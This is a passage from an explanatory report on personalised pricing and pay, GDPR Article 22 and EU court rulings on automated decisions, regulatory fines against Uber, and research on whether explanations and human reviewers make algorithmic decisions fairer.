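Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Uber's median share rose to 29%, although its average share stayed at 25%, as the company had said. Uber kept a larger share of expensive trips, so its average share per trip understates its share of the total passengers paid. For example, if it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it has kept £17 of £50, or 34%. Binns and colleagues found that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips had risen by 38% since 2020–22, to £11.70.

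These results do not show that Uber estimates what each driver will accept. The two rows of the table imply that drivers spent about 60% of their time on jobs before the change and 53% after it. The extra waiting accounts for roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Some drivers blamed the waiting on the recruitment of new drivers, which costs a platform little if it does not pay drivers while they wait. The study also had no comparison group without dynamic pricing, and its volunteers may have had more trouble with Uber than other drivers had.

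Binns and colleagues also tested how predictable pay was, using more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on trips from 2021 explained about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. A model trained on 2022 did worse for 2023 than guessing the average, so drivers could rely much less on their experience of which trips paid well. But a model trained on 2023 explained about 89% of the variation in 2024. That suggests pay still depended mostly on the trip rather than the driver, though a small personal deduction on every trip could add up over a year.

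### The drivers' claim in Amsterdam

The British drivers obtained their records through Worker Info Exchange. On 2 September 2026, its international branch filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court on behalf of more than 240,000 drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) lists seven countries, including the UK, the Netherlands, France and Germany. The case is in Amsterdam because the Uber company responsible for drivers' data is based in the Netherlands.

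The claimants do not rely on equality law, so they need not show that drivers belong to a protected group. In Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, they accuse Uber of breaching the GDPR's rules on fairness and transparency and of unlawfully using drivers' past data to train the system that now sets their pay. They also argue that Uber's decisions on pay and work fall under Article 22, the provision on automated decisions, and they object to transfers of drivers' data to the United States, for which Uber has already been fined. They want compensation and an end to the present system. Binns and colleagues note that when earlier press reports put Uber's share of a fare as high as 47%, a spokesman replied that this was not the case averaged over a week and that the company's share had been stable for years.

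TaxiPoint reports that Oxera, a consultancy commissioned by the claimants, estimated that affected drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year in the UK since 2021 and €7,500 a year in the Netherlands since 2022. It also estimated that hourly pay in the UK had fallen by £3.44 in real terms, close to the £3.14 fall in the Oxford study, though the periods differ.

The claimants may find it hardest to prove that a breach of data protection law caused these losses. If drivers earn less mainly because they wait longer, and they wait longer because there are more of them, they might have been no better off under a fully transparent algorithm. The claimants can answer that the same system also allocates the work. Innsworth Capital, which is funding the litigation, may receive up to 25% of any compensation.

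### Disclosure or prohibition

Since 2022, EU law has required online sellers to tell consumers when they have personalised a price through automated decision-making. Sellers do not have to say which data they used or what other people pay. New York State has had a similar rule since 2025, which requires the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A customer who sees such a notice can look elsewhere, but she does not know whether she is getting a discount or paying extra.

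The FTC's draft policy would require more. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026), a business should disclose the basis for a personal price and the types of data behind it when consumers reasonably expect the price not to depend on their data. Calling a price "exclusive" would probably be misleading. The FTC says it has no authority to ban personal prices in all circumstances, and the draft leaves open whether a price can be unfair even with full disclosure. The FTC had not published a final version by mid-November 2026.

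Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle have gone further and banned what they call "surveillance pricing". New Jersey's ban covers groceries, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026), and it came with a one-year freeze on new electronic shelf labels. New York State's legislature passed a ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November. In *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported a ban in California and blamed the practice on companies' growing collection of personal data.

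New York's city council passed its own bill on 12 November by 44 votes to 5, and it was awaiting the mayor's signature two days later. The bill would bar businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, even if they told customers they were doing so. Each violation could cost up to $1,000. The bill would allow loyalty schemes that customers join voluntarily, and discounts for groups such as teachers and veterans if customers state their status themselves.

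This last condition matters because a discount can have the same effect as a surcharge. The firm in the example could set a list price of €27 and send most customers a voucher for €8 or €16, which would reproduce its personal prices exactly. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, told the FTC that many personal prices are genuine discounts and suggested comparing them with the retailer's real internal baseline price. New York's condition is easier to enforce, because a firm that may not infer who needs a voucher cannot send each customer a different one. However, it also rules out a voucher for a poor customer who belongs to none of the listed groups and has not joined a loyalty scheme.

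The bill exempts insurance and prices based on creditworthiness as assessed from credit reports, so the invented lender could still charge each applicant a different interest rate. Differences in cost can justify such prices. A borrower with a 30% risk of default costs the lender more than one with a 5% risk, whereas a customer with a low phone battery costs a ride-hailing company no more than anyone else. But the bill does not require exempt prices to reflect cost, so an insurer that raised premiums for customers who never compare offers would also fall outside the ban.

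New York's bill covers prices but not pay. In the EU, member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the Platform Work Directive, which entitles platform workers to information about the automated systems that affect their earnings. The directive does not prohibit a platform from offering two drivers different amounts for the same trip.

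## Explanation, challenge and human review

If the hypothetical lender refuses an applicant, she cannot inspect its model or other people's files, but she can ask why, dispute the answer, and ask for a person to review her case. European law supports each of these steps when software made the decision. Psychologists have also studied how much an explanation matters to people who get bad news.

### The psychologists' sense of informational justice

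The psychologist Jerald Greenberg argued in 1993 that people judge the explanation they get for a decision separately from the outcome, the procedure and the politeness of the decision-maker. He called the quality of the explanation informational justice. Jason Colquitt tested this division in 2001 with a questionnaire that other researchers have widely adopted. In the section on information, respondents say whether the decision-maker was candid, explained the procedure thoroughly and reasonably, gave details in good time, and adapted the explanation to them.

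In a study published in 1990, Greenberg found that explanations can affect behaviour. A manufacturer had temporarily cut pay by 15% at two of its plants. At one plant, managers explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while at the other they announced the cut briefly. Employee theft rose at both plants, but much more at the second.

This idea has little in common with van den Hoven's informational injustice, which concerns moving data between spheres. If the invented lender refuses an applicant because of her pharmacy records and promptly tells her so, it has explained its decision well but still used data that belong in medicine. If it uses only her income and past repayments but ignores her questions, it has used appropriate data but treated her poorly.

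Colquitt's questionnaire also measures what people think of an explanation, and they can be wrong. A lender that gives a plausible but false reason may get high ratings for candour from applicants who believe it.

### Whether explanations make decisions seem fairer

Experiments show that explaining an automated decision can make people judge it fairer, but the effect depends on what the explanation contains. In *"There Is Not Enough Information"* (2022), Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues showed people automated loan decisions with varying amounts of explanation. The amount of information affected how adequately informed participants felt, and those who felt better informed tended to trust the system more.

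The form of an explanation seems to affect people's judgements of justice only if they have seen more than one form. Reuben Binns and colleagues found this in *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), which compared several forms, including a list of the factors that counted, a statement of what would have changed the result, and a similar past case. Applicants normally get just one explanation, so they may not notice what a better one would have told them.

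People may also accept an explanation that tells them nothing. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave some users of a nutrition app real reasons for its recommendations and others empty ones. Both groups reported similar trust. The study had only 30 participants and tested low-stakes advice, but Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found something similar for bail decisions in *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020). They built a model that used race and gender, then described it to people with legal training in ways that left those features out. The misleading descriptions made participants much more willing to trust the model.

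Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) found that people were better at spotting unfair treatment of a particular defendant when the explanation showed that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of a different race. An honest explanation of a discriminatory decision should therefore lead people to rate the decision as less fair.

People's judgements of fairness also depend on the decision they receive. In an online experiment by Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020), people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this effect was larger than the effect of being told that the algorithm was heavily biased against some groups. Most of these experiments used imaginary decisions, so people might react more strongly to real losses. Even so, applicants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a lender treats people well, and a legal standard for explanations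 has to concern the content of the explanations.

### When Article 22 applies

The idea behind Article 22 of the GDPR goes back to a French law of 1978, which prohibited courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 generalised the rule. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions that must all be met for Article 22 to apply.

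First, there must be a decision. Refusing a loan is clearly one. Calculating a score looks more like preparation for a decision, and the SCHUFA case, described below, was about whether it counts as one.

Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing. According to the Article 29 Working Party, human involvement must be more than a token review, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person approves every result without considering it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud, and found that the human involvement Uber described was hardly more than symbolic.

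Third, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's introductory recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. Most targeted advertising does not have such an effect, but the Working Party thought that repeatedly advertising high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty might.

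If all three conditions are met, the decision is unlawful unless one of three exceptions applies:

- It is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has explicitly consented.

The first exception depends on what "necessary" means. The Working Party thought that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to make a first selection, but that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Suppose the invented lender's staff would need 15 minutes to review each of its 10,000 applications, at a cost of €40 an hour. Reviewing them all would take 2,500 hours and cost €100,000, a third of the lender's €300,000 profit. This is expensive but possible, so the lender would struggle to prove that it needs to decide automatically.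 It could instead have staff decide only the 4,000 cases that the model would refuse, for €40,000.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to make an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Organisations may use sensitive data in automated decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in either case with suitable safeguards.

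Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention a right to an explanation, although a non-binding recital does. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation therefore gave people only a right to general information about the system. Lawyers who disagreed pointed to Article 15, which lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice has since largely sided with these lawyers.

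### What the Court requires

The first of the two main rulings, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret and said the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score.

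The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The ruling also makes it harder for a scoring company to avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to its customers. However, a credit bureau usually has no contract with the people it scores, so it may have to rely on consent or a specific law to justify its scores.

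C-203/22 concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to assess her. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

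Dun & Bradstreet had invoked trade secrets, but the Court held that a company cannot simply refuse to answer on this ground. It must show the information to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the required information.

### A letter to a refused applicant

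Suppose the invented lender sorts people into risk bands by income, past repayments and length of employment. An adequate explanation to someone in the high-risk band might read:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €1,000. Software made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The software used your income (€1,900 a month) and time in your current job (eight months), which you gave us, and your repayments over the past two years, which we got from a credit register. The register shows two missed payments, in March and April. These counted most against you, followed by your short time in the job. Your income counted slightly in your favour. We estimate that 30 in 100 people with records like yours would not repay, and we lend only when we expect fewer than 10 in 100 not to repay. We would have approved the loan if you had missed no payments and everything else was the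 same. If any of this is wrong, or if we should know why you missed the payments, please tell us. You can ask us to have your application reviewed by a member of staff with the authority to change the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

The applicant can check the missed payments against her bank statements and explain them, for instance if her employer paid her late. She can also decide to reapply once the missed payments are more than two years old. From the estimate, she learns that 70 in 100 people like her would have repaid, which a lender might prefer not to disclose. The lender can give her all this information without disclosing the formula.

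Usually several statements about what would have changed the result are true, so the lender needs to choose among them with care. The lender could have written that three years in her job would have been enough, which might be equally correct but less useful to someone who wants to borrow next month. A model with thousands of features offers even more choice, and a lender could choose the statement that looks best.

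If the lender had used her pharmacy records, she would learn this from an honest letter. Explanations can therefore expose informational injustice in van den Hoven's sense, but they are much less useful for discovering discrimination. An applicant from group A with the same record would get the same letter, and neither applicant could tell from it that the lender refuses creditworthy applicants from B far more often than those from A. Similarly, a lender that used postcodes would have to say that her address counted against her, but she would not learn from this that the postcode was a proxy for ethnicity.

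She may also understand the decision fully and still have no grounds for getting it reversed. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed would require the lender to both describe and justify its use of each kind of data.

### The fine against Uber

The largest fine so far for automated decisions arose from a case involving Uber drivers in France. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021. Because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, the Dutch authority led the investigation and CNIL cooperated. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in July 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU.

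On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber another €824,990,000. Uber's systems had automatically suspended the accounts of drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 complainants and dates the events to between 2018 and 2022.

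The Dutch authority concluded that no human had been involved in these decisions and that they affected drivers significantly, because a driver without an account could not earn money through Uber. It found that Uber had violated the prohibition in Article 22 and had told drivers less about the automation than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board.

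Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers only one of the years in question and leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, for example because the software flagged them for taking a detour to raise the fare. The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025, so its size does not depend only on the number of victims.

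Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment. Only Meta had received a larger GDPR fine, of €1.2 billion in 2023. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. This is separate from the claim over drivers' pay filed in Amsterdam in September.

### Using data protection law against discrimination

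The decision against Uber concerned automation and information, and the Dutch authority did not find that Uber had discriminated. But customer ratings could easily produce discrimination. If some passengers gave lower ratings to drivers with a foreign accent, and the platform deactivated everyone whose average fell below 4.5 out of 5, those drivers would lose their accounts more often than others for the same quality of service.

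Data protection law has practical advantages for these drivers. They do not have to find a comparable driver without an accent or show statistically that their group does worse. They can complain together, and the authority can require the company to hand over internal documents. The maximum fine for violating Article 22 is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which may worry a large company more than a few individual claims. Drivers can also use the right of access to obtain their own records and combine them, as the 258 British drivers in the study of Uber's dynamic pay did.

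However, the platform could comply with data protection law and continue to discriminate. It could tell drivers about the 4.5 threshold and have an employee consider each case before deactivating the account. If the employee accepts the ratings without questioning them, the same drivers will lose their accounts. The GDPR's fairness requirement might still apply, and one of the regulation's recitals mentions preventing discriminatory effects. But showing that the ratings are unfair would require much the same evidence as a discrimination claim.

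Complaints about automation are therefore most useful for getting information and stopping an organisation from acting without any human check. The drivers would probably still need equality law to challenge the threshold itself.

### Whether human reviewers correct discrimination

Article 22 assumes that human involvement protects people. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested this assumption with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues describe the experiment in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Some participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system programmed to be fair, and others with recommendations from an ordinary system that discriminated.

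Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions were less biased by gender when the system was fair, but participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to override the system. The decisions had no consequences for real applicants, which may have made participants less careful, but they were professionals in the relevant fields. The choice of system affected discrimination more than their review did.

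Reviewers can also introduce discrimination. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied Kentucky judges after a 2011 reform recommended release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. She reported that judges departed from this recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same moderate score.

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, points in the other direction. An algorithm there scores reports of possible child neglect, and staff decide which ones to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions and found a gap of 9 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The gap would have been 20 points if staff had simply followed the algorithm. An earlier study of the same county, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), found that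 staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when a technical fault had made its score wrong.

The Allegheny staff had information that the algorithm did not, such as what the caller had alleged. This probably helps explain why they did better than the participants in the European experiment. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

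Suppose a reviewer at the invented lender has no new information and approves 400 of the 4,000 refused applicants at random. About 280 would repay and 120 would default, so the lender would lose €80,000 under the profits and losses assumed earlier. The reviewer can do better only with information the model lacked, such as proof that an applicant missed payments because her employer paid her late. The right to express a point of view therefore matters as much as the right to human intervention.

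A lender would also have to check its reviewers for discrimination. If they reverse 20% of the refusals in A and 10% of those in B, 200 more people in A and 300 more in B get loans. The approval rate rises from 80% to 84% in A and from 40% to 46% in B. The gap between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 38, although a refused applicant from B is half as likely to succeed on review. An auditor who looked only at final approval rates would miss the difference in reversal rates.

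Explaining the model to reviewers does not solve the problem either. In a 2024 study, Schoeffer and colleagues asked people to identify someone's occupation from a short biography, with help from an AI system that highlighted the words it had relied on. When the system highlighted gendered words, people more often overrode recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted more of its stereotyped errors. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

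In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies can make it easier to adopt bad systems by giving false reassurance. Agencies should therefore have to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and the Allegheny results suggest that some could.

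Most of this research concerns people who check decisions before they take effect. A reviewer who hears a complaint afterwards has a specific objection to consider, which may help. But only people who know they can request a review and have time to do so will complain, so review on request will do little for the rest.

### Rules in Britain, California and the AI Act

On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in UK law. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions without relying on a contract, consent or a specific law, but they must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. For example, a lender no longer has to show that automation is necessary, but a refused applicant can still ask for a human review. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data. Ministers can issue regulations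 on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, cover technology that replaces or largely replaces human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, health care and loans. Human review takes a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Businesses must give notice before using the technology and explain its logic and the outcome to people who ask. People can also opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human reviewer. But California's privacy statute exempts much of the data covered by a federal financial privacy law, so many loan applicants will not benefit.

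In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act provides a further right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, even if a human makes the decision. The person can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help a loan applicant who was not covered by Article 22 of the GDPR because a loan officer had considered her score carefully enough before deciding. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

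NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a separate chapter, which the postponement may not cover directly. But the right applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

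| Rule | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | An explanation; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest | May 2018 |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Without meaningful human involvement, with significant effects | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | February 2026 |
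| California | Automated or nearly so, in listed areas | An explanation and, with exceptions, an opt-out | January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of certain high-risk systems | An explanation of the system's role and the decision | Probably December 2027 |

A consumer credit directive adopted in 2023 gives borrowers in the EU the right to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. The directive is due to apply from 20 November 2026, so borrowers may not have to wait for the AI Act. Lenders that use automated processing must also disclose this to the applicants they refuse.

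### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22. The current version gives people "the right not to be subject to" automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission's version would state that an organisation may make such decisions, but only under certain conditions. Those conditions would be much the same as the current exceptions. The change might matter less than it seems, because the Court had already interpreted the current wording as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

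The Commission's proposed change to the contract exception would have more effect. It would allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The invented lender could then argue that it needs software to offer instant loans, even though its staff could assess the applications for €100,000. It would still have to offer human intervention after a refusal, but people would make far fewer of the initial assessments.

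The member states moved away from the proposal early. The digital rights network EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure from the first compromise text. A later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, restored the phrase "right not to be subject to". However, one of its recitals appears to keep the Commission's point that the fact that a human could make a decision does not rule out automating it. The member states could therefore preserve the form of the right while making the contract exception easier to use.

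The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) reported in June that a further draft had left these provisions unchanged. White's summary of the position member states agreed on 21 October does not mention Article 22, so the May and June drafts remain the best guide to what member states want on it.

The European Parliament is moving in a similar direction. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The current Article 22 remains in force for now.
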